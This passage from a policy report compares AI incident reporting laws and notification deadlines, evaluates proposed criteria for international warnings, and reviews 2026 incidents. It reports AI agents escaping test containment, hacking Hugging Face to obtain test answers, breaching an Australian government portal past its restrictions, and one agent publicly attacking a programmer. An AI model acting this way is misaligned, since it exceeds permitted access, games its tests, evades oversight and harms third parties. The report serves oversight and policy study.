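| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Critical safety incident, in most cases one that has caused death, injury or catastrophe | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | The Office may inform the federal government |
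| New York, RAISE Act (takes effect 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | No duty to tell other countries |
| China, cyber incident rules (in force since November 2025) | Cyber incident above a set severity, with or without AI | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other network operators | Sector regulator and police, or the provincial cyberspace office | The national cyberspace authority, for major incidents |

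Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor may find an incident that a company overlooked or chose not to report, which a reporting deadline alone cannot do.

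California's law requires companies to report the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer in the earlier example of a stolen model would therefore have had no duty to tell California when it discovered the theft. Even if no one has been hurt, a company must report a model that deceives it in order to evade its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

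China's rules require the fastest reporting, but they cover networks rather than AI models. An AI company would have to report a serious break-in because it runs a network, but it probably would not have to report that a model had behaved dangerously in an internal test. China's other duties mostly concern content. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to remove unlawful material and report it, which the Future of Life Institute distinguishes from reporting catastrophic risks.

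In February 2025 China also added AI security incidents to its national emergency plan, which covers dangers such as earthquakes and epidemics. The plan organises the government's own response and sets no separate deadline for AI companies. It does suggest that Chinese officials think they should prepare for an AI emergency. A government that has already decided who handles such emergencies at home will find it easier to name a contact point for other countries.

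### What the EU postponed in 2026

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act formally applies from 2 August 2026, as planned, but it binds only the providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring, policing or running critical infrastructure. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

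The duty to report is therefore in force before the rules that determine who must obey it. A cautious company could report anyway, but a regulator would probably struggle to punish one that didn't. Systems already on the market when the classification rules start will stay outside the Act unless their makers significantly change the design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

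The supporting arrangements were late too. The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025 and tried to align it with the OECD's framework. It had not issued the final version by summer 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Member states had to designate supervisory authorities by August 2025, but several had not done so a year later. A company with an incident in one of those countries might not know where to send its report.

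Even when Article 73 takes full effect, its trigger will leave gaps. The Act's definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, covers death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights law, and a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Engineers can usually restore power after a power cut, so a company could argue that even a large one was reversible.

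Article 55 of the EU AI Act matters more for warnings about frontier AI. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The 2026 changes did not delay this requirement. According to the law firm Reed Smith, enforcement began on 2 August 2026, but models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

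"Without undue delay" is vague, but the Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for companies that have signed it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Most leading Western developers signed in 2025, but Meta refused. Companies that have not signed must still obey Article 55, but the fixed deadlines do not apply to them.

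### When one government must tell another

None of these laws requires a government to warn a foreign country about an AI incident. California's emergency office may, but need not, pass a report to the federal government, which conducts the country's foreign relations. In China, reports go up to the national authorities, and the rules do not provide for sending them abroad.

The EU's internal reporting route is the closest thing to an international duty to report AI incidents. Suppose Article 73 of the EU's AI Act is fully in effect, and an AI system that helps run Italy's electricity network fails and does lasting damage to the network.

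1. The company reports to the Italian authority within two days. It can send an incomplete report first and the details later.
2. The Italian authority immediately notifies the Commission, whether or not it has acted on the report itself.
3. The authority takes appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.
4. If the danger extends beyond Italy, the Commission can alert the other member states through the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products.

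In the second step, a national government has a legal duty to report a specific AI incident to a body outside its control. This makes sense because a product that fails in Italy is probably on sale in France too, and companies likewise offer AI models in most of the world. But EU members have given the Commission the power to take them to court if they break the rules, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China agreeing to that. Countries outside the EU have no right to receive anything through this route.

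Under the 2026 changes, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report incidents to the AI Office rather than to a national authority. The AI Office must then promptly inform the member state where the company or its legal representative is located. If an American company with a representative in Ireland built a system that injured people in Poland, the AI Office would have to tell Ireland. It may well tell Poland too, but the new provision does not require it to, so Poland has a weaker claim to the information than Ireland, even though the victims are in Poland.

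### Adding up the delay

These deadlines limit how fast any international warning could be. Suppose governments agreed to notify each other within 24 hours of receiving a company's report, a deadline similar to the one for disease outbreaks. The table adds those 24 hours to the time each law gives the company to report. For China, it also includes the time allowed for a major incident to reach the national authorities.

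| Law and type of incident | Time before the national government must know | Total with 24 hours between states |
|---|---|---|
| EU Article 73, most serious incidents | 15 days | 16 days |
| California, most critical safety incidents | 15 days | 16 days |
| EU Article 73, a death | 10 days | 11 days |
| EU Code of Practice, theft of weights | 5 days | 6 days |
| New York | 3 days | 4 days |
| EU Article 73, critical infrastructure | 2 days | 3 days |
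| California, imminent danger to people | 1 day | 2 days |
| China, most network operators | 5 hours | 29 hours |
| China, critical infrastructure | 1.5 hours | 25.5 hours |

The table is optimistic for the EU and the American states because it assumes that the first official to read the report immediately sees that it matters to other countries, and that California or New York tells Washington without delay. Every period also begins only when the company knows about the incident. In the stolen-model example, the company confirmed the theft on day 10. Under the Code of Practice, it would have had until day 15 to report, and other states would have heard by day 16. However, these are maximum times, and a responsible company would report a real emergency much sooner.

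A cyberattack can be over long before any of these deadlines. In a 2025 test, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, simulated a ransomware attack using AI at every stage. The attack went from first access to stealing data in 25 minutes. A company that sells security has an interest in alarming figures, and real networks vary a great deal. Still, 16 days is more than 900 times as long as the simulated attack took, and even the shortest Chinese total is about 60 times as long.

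A notification between governments would come too late for the first victim of an attack like that, but it could help the next one if it arrives in time. The AI-assisted intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 were aimed at about 30 organisations, and the company spent roughly ten days investigating them and banning the accounts involved. A government that had waited 16 days for a warning would have received it after the campaign was largely over.

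For most American and European incidents, companies' reporting deadlines add far more delay than the deadline between governments. If states cut their own deadline from 24 hours to one, a 16-day total would fall by only 6%, to just over 15 days, though China's total would fall from 29 hours to six. Lawmakers could shorten the companies' deadlines by requiring a brief first report within a day or so. Article 73 already permits incomplete first reports but leaves the choice to the company.

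### What other industries learned about reporting

Wei and Heim looked for lessons in nine American industries where accidents can be deadly or very costly: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe any reporting system by seven choices, which they call "dimensions". The last column of the table applies their scheme to California's law.

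| Dimension | Options | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Mainly accountability |
| Who sends and receives reports | Companies, employees, users, victims, outsiders, governments | Developers and the public report to a state office |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety, and some security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss or actual harm | Mostly actual harm |
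| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens after a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Optional sharing, and a yearly anonymised summary |

The choice of goal affects most of the other choices. People report their own mistakes more freely if nobody will punish them, so one system rarely serves both learning and accountability well. American aviation solves this by having several systems. In the best known, the aviation regulator has NASA, which has no power over airlines, collect the reports. NASA removes the names, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since the 1970s.

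The American rail industry copied this approach with much less success. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate as readily as airlines, because they compete fiercely and already disclose little about their models. That is a good reason to make reporting compulsory for serious incidents and keep it voluntary for lesser ones.

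Near misses are the strongest argument for also having a voluntary system. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, a law like California's will capture only a small share of the events that reveal a weakness. A government could then go years without receiving a report and wrongly conclude that it had nothing to worry about.

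Companies also exploit gaps in definitions. Some American states did not require companies to report stolen data if it was encrypted, and companies stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. California's law has a condition that a theft of weights must have caused death or injury. This could also let companies stay silent, since it may be impossible to prove that a stolen model contributed to a particular attack.

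Too many separate reporting rules make it difficult for anyone to keep track of all the incidents. This has happened in cybersecurity, where 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. American AI laws have started to create the same problem, with different state offices receiving reports on different timetables. Another country could learn of an incident from the federal government only if the state office that received the report had passed it on.

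Wei and Heim deliberately left out emergencies and concentrated on safety and rights incidents rather than security breaches such as stolen model weights. A system built for their two goals, learning and accountability, is also poorly suited to urgent warning. A regulator deciding whether to fine a company can wait 15 days for a careful report, but a neighbouring country needs a warning sooner to protect its hospitals.

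A direct lesson for international arrangements comes from the IAEA's system for learning from incidents at nuclear power plants, which is separate from its emergency alerts. A country generally needs a national reporting system before it can join. National officials then filter the reports and send on only those that could matter elsewhere. This requirement makes sense for nuclear power because every country in the system has plants, but for AI it would exclude most of the world. A country with no AI companies and no reporting law may still be the first to find an attack in its hospitals' records, so it should be able to send and receive urgent warnings from the start.

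## Which AI incidents should be notified abroad, and how proposed criteria performed in tests

When a government learns of an AI incident, it has to decide whether other countries need to know. AI laws outside the EU offer almost no guidance on this. Gomez and colleagues, from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce and the non-profit The Future Society, tried to write rules for the decision.

The proposed criteria are eight questions, asked in a fixed order. They were derived from California's SB 53, the EU AI Act, the EU's Code of Practice and eight sets of incident rules from other fields, such as public health, banking and aviation, and were tested on ten incidents.

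Officials escalate an incident if it calls for a joint international response, send an alert if other countries or developers mainly need information or help, and otherwise discard it. Escalations and alerts would both begin with a notification to other states. A discarded incident leads to no international action, but national authorities may still have a lot of work to do on it.

### Eight questions in a fixed order

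| Gate | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a causal factor? | Continue | Discard |
| 2 | Is the AI system in scope? | Continue | Discard |
| 3 | Does the incident involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, stolen model weights or loss of control? | Escalate | Continue |
| 4 | Is it part of a broader pattern? | Continue, and judge the group as one incident | Continue, and judge it alone |
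| 5a | Has it caused a recognised type of harm? | Go to 5b | Go to 6 |
| 5b | Is the harm severe or catastrophic? | Escalate | Continue |
| 6 | Does its spread across borders call for international action? | Escalate, or alert in milder cases | Continue |
| 7 | Does irreversible harm in one country affect others? | Escalate | Continue |
| 8 | Was it a serious near miss that could happen elsewhere? | Alert | Discard |

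At gate 1, officials also record how confident they are. They should discard an incident only if they are fairly sure that AI played no part. If they are unsure, they keep it and look for more evidence.

Gate 3 is an always-notify list, borrowed from the WHO rules on diseases such as smallpox. It requires notification, even if nobody has been hurt, in three cases: an AI system has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; somebody has stolen the weights of a model that would greatly assist misuse, and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained; or a developer cannot confirm that it can correct or shut down its system. Gomez and colleagues justify this list because there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the damage.

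Officials who apply the gates literally and in order could discard incidents that are on this list. For example, if human thieves copy a model's weights, a strict official could discard the case at gate 1 because AI didn't cause the theft. Gomez and colleagues clearly don't intend that, and moving gate 3 to the front would remove the doubt.

At Gate 4, officials check for earlier incidents with the same root cause. They look back about 30 days for a shared technical cause, such as the same model or training data. They look back about 60 days for similar uses or victims, and about 90 days for the same bad behaviour in different companies' models, which takes longest to notice.

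The two parts of gate 5 use a list of ten types of harm, from physical injury to damage to democratic norms, and a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). An incident that reaches level 4 in any one type escalates immediately. This rule is hard to reconcile with the stated aim of acting internationally only where a national response falls short. An AI failure that killed several patients in one hospital would be reported abroad before anyone had asked whether it concerned another country. It would be better to apply the questions about borders to severe incidents too. That change would not have altered any of the ten test results, because every incident that escalated also crossed a border.

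Gate 6 has the opposite weakness, because confirmed harm in two countries is enough to escalate an incident, however small the harm. Two small online frauds using AI-generated photographs, one in France and one in Belgium, would qualify. If harm is spreading towards a second country but has not yet reached it, the incident escalates only if stopping it requires action abroad or the harm is irreversible. Otherwise, it leads to an alert.

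For gate 7, officials ask whether someone can stop the harmful process, regain control of the system, restore its technical state, and repair the damage to society. At each stage, they estimate the share of the damage that nobody can undo, from 0 to 1, using the highest figure consistent with the first reports. If control is permanently lost, every later stage scores 1. Starting from the worst case is sensible when a mistake cannot be reversed, but it produces more false alarms.

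States could adjust all these thresholds. A cautious group could escalate at level 3 and a sceptical one only at level 5, without redrawing the flow chart.

### What happened to the ten incidents

The team took nine of its ten cases from the public AI Incident Database. For each case, they asked which gate would have decided the outcome and what evidence was available at the time. They then altered some facts to see whether the outcome changed.

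| Incident | Outcome | Deciding gate and reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Anthropic's Claude for espionage in several countries, 2025 | Escalate | 5b: severe damage to critical infrastructure |
| Users of xAI's chatbot Grok create sexualised images of real people, including children, 2026 | Escalate | 6: investigations in 12 jurisdictions |
| Researchers find an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, 2026 | Alert | 8: a near miss that other platforms could repeat |
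| Chatbot users develop delusions, dependence or suicidal thoughts, 2025 onwards | Escalate | 6: cross-border harm, including deaths |
| An AI agent publishes an attack on a programmer who rejected its code, 2026 | Alert | 8: could be severe if many agents did it |
| Indian police disrupt an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, 2025 | Discard | 1: no known link to AI |
| Israel's military reportedly uses AI to choose targets in Gaza, reported in 2024 | Discard | 2: military use |
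| OpenAI does not tell police about a user who later carries out a school shooting in Canada, 2026 | Discard | 1: AI did not cause the attack |
| Russian military intelligence runs an AI-assisted influence campaign, 2024–2026 | Escalate | 5b: severe harm from the linked incidents together |
| A Russian network plants propaganda for AI models to learn from, 2024 onwards | Escalate | 5b: severe harm to public information |

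All three discards are questionable. In the ricin case, nobody knew whether the accused had used AI. He was a doctor who already knew some toxicology, and the police and OpenAI would have any record of what he had asked a chatbot. The written rule for gate 1 keeps an unclear case in the process while officials investigate, so "discard" seems wrong. Gomez and colleagues wonder whether the gate needs a "hold" status. If the police had confirmed that an AI system helped to make the ricin, the case would have gone straight to escalation at gate 3.

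The targeting systems were probably the most harmful case, although Israel's military disputes the reports about them. As described, gate 2 excludes no field, but the team discarded this case because it was military. A summary by Gomez and Machado in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* also treats military use as a possible reason to exclude an incident. Governments would probably insist on such an exclusion anyway. The paper suggests at least recording these cases and referring them to defence channels.

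In the Canadian case, OpenAI had closed the user's account over violent chats but judged that the chats did not meet its threshold for calling the police. Gomez and colleagues use this case as their main example of the danger of waiting too long, but their own rules would not have triggered a warning.

The paper also contradicts itself about the incidents that escalated. It rates the combined harm from the Grok images at level 3 in one place and at level 4 or 5 in another. It rates the psychological harm to chatbot users at level 4, which should have led to escalation at gate 5b, but then attributes the escalation to gate 6. These errors don't change the final outcomes, but officials working under pressure would probably make more of them.

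The test is better at exposing faults in the criteria than at showing that they work. The same team wrote the rules, chose the incidents and decided the scores, and had no agreed set of right answers to compare the scores with. The team deliberately picked difficult cases, so although half escalated, the test can't show how many ordinary incidents would. The Russian propaganda network also appears twice, once on its own and once as part of the wider influence campaign.

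Gate 3, which matters most for urgent warnings, affected the outcome only in the invented variants. None of the ten real cases involved stolen weights, confirmed help with a weapon, or a developer that had lost the ability to shut down its system.

Even if ten incidents had been chosen at random and the criteria had judged all of them correctly, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%. But one clear failure is enough to show that a rule needs repair, and the team found several.

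### Waiting for somebody to be hurt

The paper identifies four faults in existing reporting rules. The most urgent is that companies often don't have to report an incident until harm is confirmed.

Gomez and colleagues are right about SB 53 but cite the wrong part of it. They take its definition of a critical safety incident from the Labor Code, where it applies to whistleblower protections. That definition, as reproduced by FindLaw, includes thefts of model weights that lead to property damage. The duty to report uses a separate definition in the Business and Professions Code. Under that definition, a theft counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. An analysis for the California State Assembly gives the same definition.

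The law is therefore slightly narrower than some passages of the paper suggest, which strengthens the criticism. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, the condition of death or injury was added in late amendments, so it was probably deliberate. The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger does not extend the law's coverage, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. The paper correctly notes that the law does not require harm to have occurred when a model deceives its developer to escape its controls.

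The criticism applies less fully in Europe because, although the EU AI Act also relies mostly on harm, the Code of Practice lists the theft of model weights separately. The bigger gap in Europe concerns weapons. If a chatbot gave someone expert instructions for making a pathogen and no attack followed, neither the Act nor SB 53 would clearly require a report.

An always-notify list would fix this, but some of its triggers would be imprecise. Chatbots routinely answer questions about chemistry and biology, and reasonable experts could disagree about when an answer becomes "expert-level assistance". Theft of model weights is a much clearer trigger, because investigators can usually agree on whether somebody copied a file.

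### Harm that only adds up

Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 requires a company to combine small incidents and report the total. This matters in cases like Grok's, where users at the peak were producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. A single image might rate level 2 or 3, but millions of them across a platform with hundreds of millions of users are a more serious incident.

The EU's financial rules handle this better. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at banks and other financial firms, requires a firm to add together incidents with the same root cause over six months and compare the total with fixed thresholds.

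The shorter periods at gate 4 would sometimes end before related incidents could be linked. Investigators connected parts of the Russian influence campaign months or years after they happened, when a 90-day window would have closed, and the paper has no procedure for reopening a closed window. The campaign qualified for escalation in the test partly because the team already knew how its parts were connected. Allowing officials to reopen old cases whenever new evidence connects them would be a better rule than any fixed number of days.

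A central body also needs to collect reports from several companies, because a single company can spot repeated failures in its own model but not the same behaviour across the industry. The paper recommends that developers start sharing totals and trends voluntarily, for example through the Frontier Model Forum.

The severity scale still has problems when incidents are added up. An AI system can cause level 3 harm to privacy, civil rights and people's health at once without reaching level 4, because officials judge each type of harm separately. The scale also does not account for the victims' age. Nearly 10% of the Grok material recovered by the research group AI Forensics showed minors in sexual activities, but this did not raise the score.

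### Legal tests that take too long

One kind of serious incident in the EU AI Act is an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". To apply this definition during an emergency, a company would have to identify all the relevant obligations, work out what a breach would look like in its own data, and decide whether one had occurred, which might take a court years.

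DORA is much easier to apply. An incident is major if it affects a critical service and passes set thresholds, such as more than 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, effects in at least two EU countries, or losses above €100,000. Gomez and colleagues recommend that regulators agree on similar measurable substitutes for legal terms before an incident happens.

Numerical thresholds would help, but an AI developer often doesn't know how many people its model has harmed, whereas a bank knows who its clients are and when its payment system stopped. Thresholds can also exclude obvious emergencies. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by death or serious injury to more than 50 people, so an event that threatened exactly 50 would not qualify on that basis.

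Some terms in the proposed criteria are so vague that two officials could easily disagree about whether a stolen model gives a "significant uplift in misuse risk", or whether harm is "substantial" (level 3) or "severe" (level 4). The most practical solution is probably to list the models whose theft would require notification, and to update the list whenever a company releases a stronger model.

### Harm with no clear beginning

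Some harm from AI is continuous, so it does not count as an incident. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania, psychosis or suicidal thinking. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe potential for "disempowerment", such as a distorted view of reality, in fewer than 1 in 1,000. It found mild potential in 1 in 70 to 1 in 50.

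At gate 6, a harm like this would qualify for escalation every day because people use the same chatbots in many countries. Other governments would soon ignore the warnings. But if officials sent none, they could miss a sudden deterioration.

The proposed remedy is to watch for abnormal change, as banks do with fraud. A bank expects some fraud every week and investigates when losses rise well above the usual level. For AI, companies would have to agree on what to count, then measure it continuously. Regulators would decide how large an increase required a report.

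Suppose that 700 of every million users normally show signs of serious distress, which matches OpenAI's figure of 0.07%, and that regulators allow an increase of 20%, to 840. If a new version of the chatbot raised the rate to 900, the company would have to report it. But if the number of users doubled and the rate stayed at 700, the company would not have to report anything, even though twice as many people were in distress. Regulators would therefore need to monitor the total as well as the rate.

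A gradual increase is harder to catch. If the rate rises by 5% a month and the company resets its "normal" level every month, no single increase comes near the 20% limit, but after a year the rate is 80% higher. Comparing each month with a fixed starting level would catch this. The method would still detect only change, so governments would have to decide whether the starting level was acceptable, which each company now largely decides for itself.

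### The cost of too many warnings

A lower threshold catches more real dangers but also produces more false alarms. Gomez and colleagues recognise this trade-off at gate 1, where acting on weak evidence could cause needless disruption and damage confidence in the system, while waiting could let harm spread. They do not estimate how often either would happen, and could not have done so from ten difficult cases.

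The following example uses invented figures. Companies and agencies report 1,000 AI incidents in a year, of which ten are real dangers to other countries. The table shows what happens if recipients pay less attention as false alarms become more common.

| Threshold | Real dangers notified | False alarms | Share of warnings that are real | Share of warnings that recipients act on | Real dangers acted on |
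|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 5 | 50% | 90% | 4.5 |
| Medium | 8 | 32 | 20% | 75% | 6 |
| Low | 10 | 190 | 5% | 30% | 3 |

The low threshold catches every real danger but protects the fewest countries, because recipients ignore most of the warnings. It would protect more countries than the medium threshold only if recipients acted on more than 60% of the warnings.

Ignoring the warnings could be a mistake even when only 5% are real. Suppose each response costs a country $1 million and responding to a real danger saves it $50 million. Acting on 20 warnings, one of them real, would cost $20 million and save $50 million. But an official who disrupts hospitals for 19 false alarms may lose their job before the twentieth warning arrives.

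Having both escalations and alerts reduces the trade-off between thresholds. In the example, governments could send the 40 warnings that pass the medium threshold as urgent and the other 160 as routine alerts. If recipients still acted on 75% of the urgent warnings and 30% of the routine ones, they would respond to an average of 6.6 real dangers, more than under any single threshold. This works only if senders are strict about what they call urgent. A rule that escalates any harm in two countries, however small, would soon fill the urgent channel with trivial cases.

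Senders can also make false alarms less harmful by asking for less disruptive action. A false alarm that asks hospitals to check their logs is much easier to forgive than one that tells them to disconnect their computers.

### What experts said at the Athens Roundtable

On 4 December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries discussed serious AI incidents at a closed session of the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference that met in London that year. They included people from governments, AI companies, safety institutes, the OECD and UNESCO. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, published by the organiser, The Future Society, presents ideas that had notable but not necessarily unanimous support.

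The participants worried that a definition could miss early warning signs or create too much noise. As a compromise, they suggested making reports compulsory for severe incidents and voluntary for near misses. This is consistent with the case for separate urgent and routine channels, but it is not independent support for the eight criteria, because The Future Society also helped to produce those criteria.

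The group also complained that incidents still come to light mainly through journalists, social media and lawsuits, and discussed compulsory reporting, outside audits and better protection for whistleblowers. It noted that much of the technical knowledge is in AI safety institutes, which usually can't enforce rules, and that many of the regulators who can enforce them lack this knowledge. A regulator that receives a report may therefore need an institute's help to recognise that the incident matters abroad.

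The participants disagreed about how much to demand of companies before an incident occurs. Some wanted companies to identify plausible accidents and prepare for them before releasing a model. Others thought such duties would be speculative, burdensome and hard to defend politically. Most favoured common international practices, but some doubted that countries with different tolerance for risk could agree on them. The recommendations were fairly modest: secure channels for incidents that affect several countries, and national systems that can exchange information without being identical.

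Their most useful warning was that many response plans exist only on paper. Staff may never have practised them, or may have trained before the technology changed. The group recommended regular drills like those in aviation and nuclear power. Gomez and colleagues would add a standing record of how well each country could cope with an AI incident, since officials have to judge this at gate 6 and cannot work it out during an emergency. They suggest copying WHO, whose members assess themselves every year on 15 capacities, using 35 indicators. Governments tend to rate themselves generously, so drills would probably reveal more.

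The Athens session was a discussion rather than a drill, and no published exercise from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested criteria like these by having governments send each other AI warnings. A good exercise would give officials in several countries the same incidents, one piece of evidence at a time, without telling them how each case ended. It would include many routine incidents as well as stolen weights and escaped agents. The organisers could then measure how often officials reached the same decision, how long they took, and how many false alarms they sent.

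## The AI incidents of 2026 and who was told about them

Several incidents in 2026 showed how news of an AI danger reaches other governments when there is no agreed procedure. Companies published detailed timelines of what their AI agents had done, but they rarely gave the date they first contacted a government, so some of the steps by which the news spread remain unknown in each case.

### Claude Mythos Preview

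In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations instead of releasing it to the public. The company had shown that the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, and it wanted to give defenders time to fix them. Nobody had used the model in an attack.

Anthropic said at the time that it had been discussing the model with American officials, but did not say when those talks began. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested it the same month. It is unclear which other governments heard about the model before the public did. A country with no organisation in the group had to wait for others to repair the software that its hospitals and banks used.

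Anthropic also disclosed a near miss. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* reports that a researcher had challenged an early version of Mythos to escape from an isolated system and message the researcher. It did so, then took further steps that nobody had asked for to reach the wider internet. Three months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment without being challenged to. Every government and developer could have read about the first case, but no office was responsible for asking whether it could happen elsewhere.

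The American government's known response was mostly domestic. The Trump administration temporarily restricted Anthropic and OpenAI to stop adversaries from misusing their technology, according to a Washington Post story relayed by the Czech website natoaktual.cz. In June, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in a joint statement that serious AI-driven cyberattacks were months away. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* notes that the agencies named no AI company. The statement was public and probably useful, but it was not a notification because it described a trend rather than a specific danger that had arisen.

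### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for developers around the world. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity; staff on call let the test continue |
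| About 9 July | An agent tries to leave its test environment |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face reports the intrusion to law enforcement |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public, without knowing whose agents they were |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects the activity and begins to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face and realises that its own agents were responsible |
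| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23 July | The White House is reported to be monitoring the incident |
| Unknown | OpenAI first tells the US government |
| Unknown | Any other government receives a private warning |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the intrusion to find out what its agents had done, and announced it a day later. A strict reporting deadline would have made almost no difference, because the reporting period would have begun only on 20 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's own account, that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the breach had affected it. Four days later, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again about stolen credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI connected the two investigations only after that second contact.

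The earlier signs offered a better chance to warn others. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the June alert, two weeks before the intrusion. A near-miss report that day could have given other developers time to check their own test environments. But it would have described odd behaviour inside one company's network, and a foreign ministry would have had little reason to treat it as urgent.

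Hugging Face, the victim, did most of the detection. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff used AI to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. They first tried leading commercial models, but the safeguards blocked their requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to a Chinese developer's open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A government that receives an AI warning may need the same kind of tool ready in advance.

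Somebody had already alerted the FBI by the time OpenAI noticed the breach at Hugging Face, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI said Reuters had made several errors but did not identify them. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI had been in touch with the US government since learning of the breach, and a spokesperson confirmed contact with law enforcement and "other government authorities", Business Standard reported. Neither gave a date or named an agency. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026) shows that the White House was following events by 23 July, but they were already public by then.

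No private warning to a foreign government has come to light. France had an interest, since Hugging Face's founders are French and it has an office in Paris. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued a statement on 5 August about incidents caused by tests of advanced AI, but the statement does not show when the centre first knew of them.

The first public account was also incomplete. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the break-in at Hugging Face but mentioned no other victim. A week later, a manager at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, told reporters that the agents had also broken into a customer's systems (Axios, *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). The same day, OpenAI disclosed that its models had entered four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more in other tests. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth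 hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted Hugging Face's long report with OpenAI's short one. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August. The report attributed most of the activity to a research model used only internally, according to Avcioglu (2026) in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*.

Details normally change during an investigation, and that is no reason to delay a first message. But a government that had relied only on the July announcement would not have known to look for victims in its own country.

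### An Australian portal and a public mailbox

The Australian government was one such victim. On 18 June, more than three weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine during an internal test. When a government website blocked some of the information, the agent got around the restriction and opened files that were not public. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) calls this possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

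| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the Medicare statistics portal | – |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 30 |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the country's signals intelligence agency | 5 |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 8 |

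TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the dates up to 15 September. More than half of the 97 days passed before OpenAI knew about the breach, which Australia's own systems had not detected either. OpenAI then waited 30 days to tell Australia, which is much harder to excuse. Halfway through that period, it published its technical report on Hugging Face.

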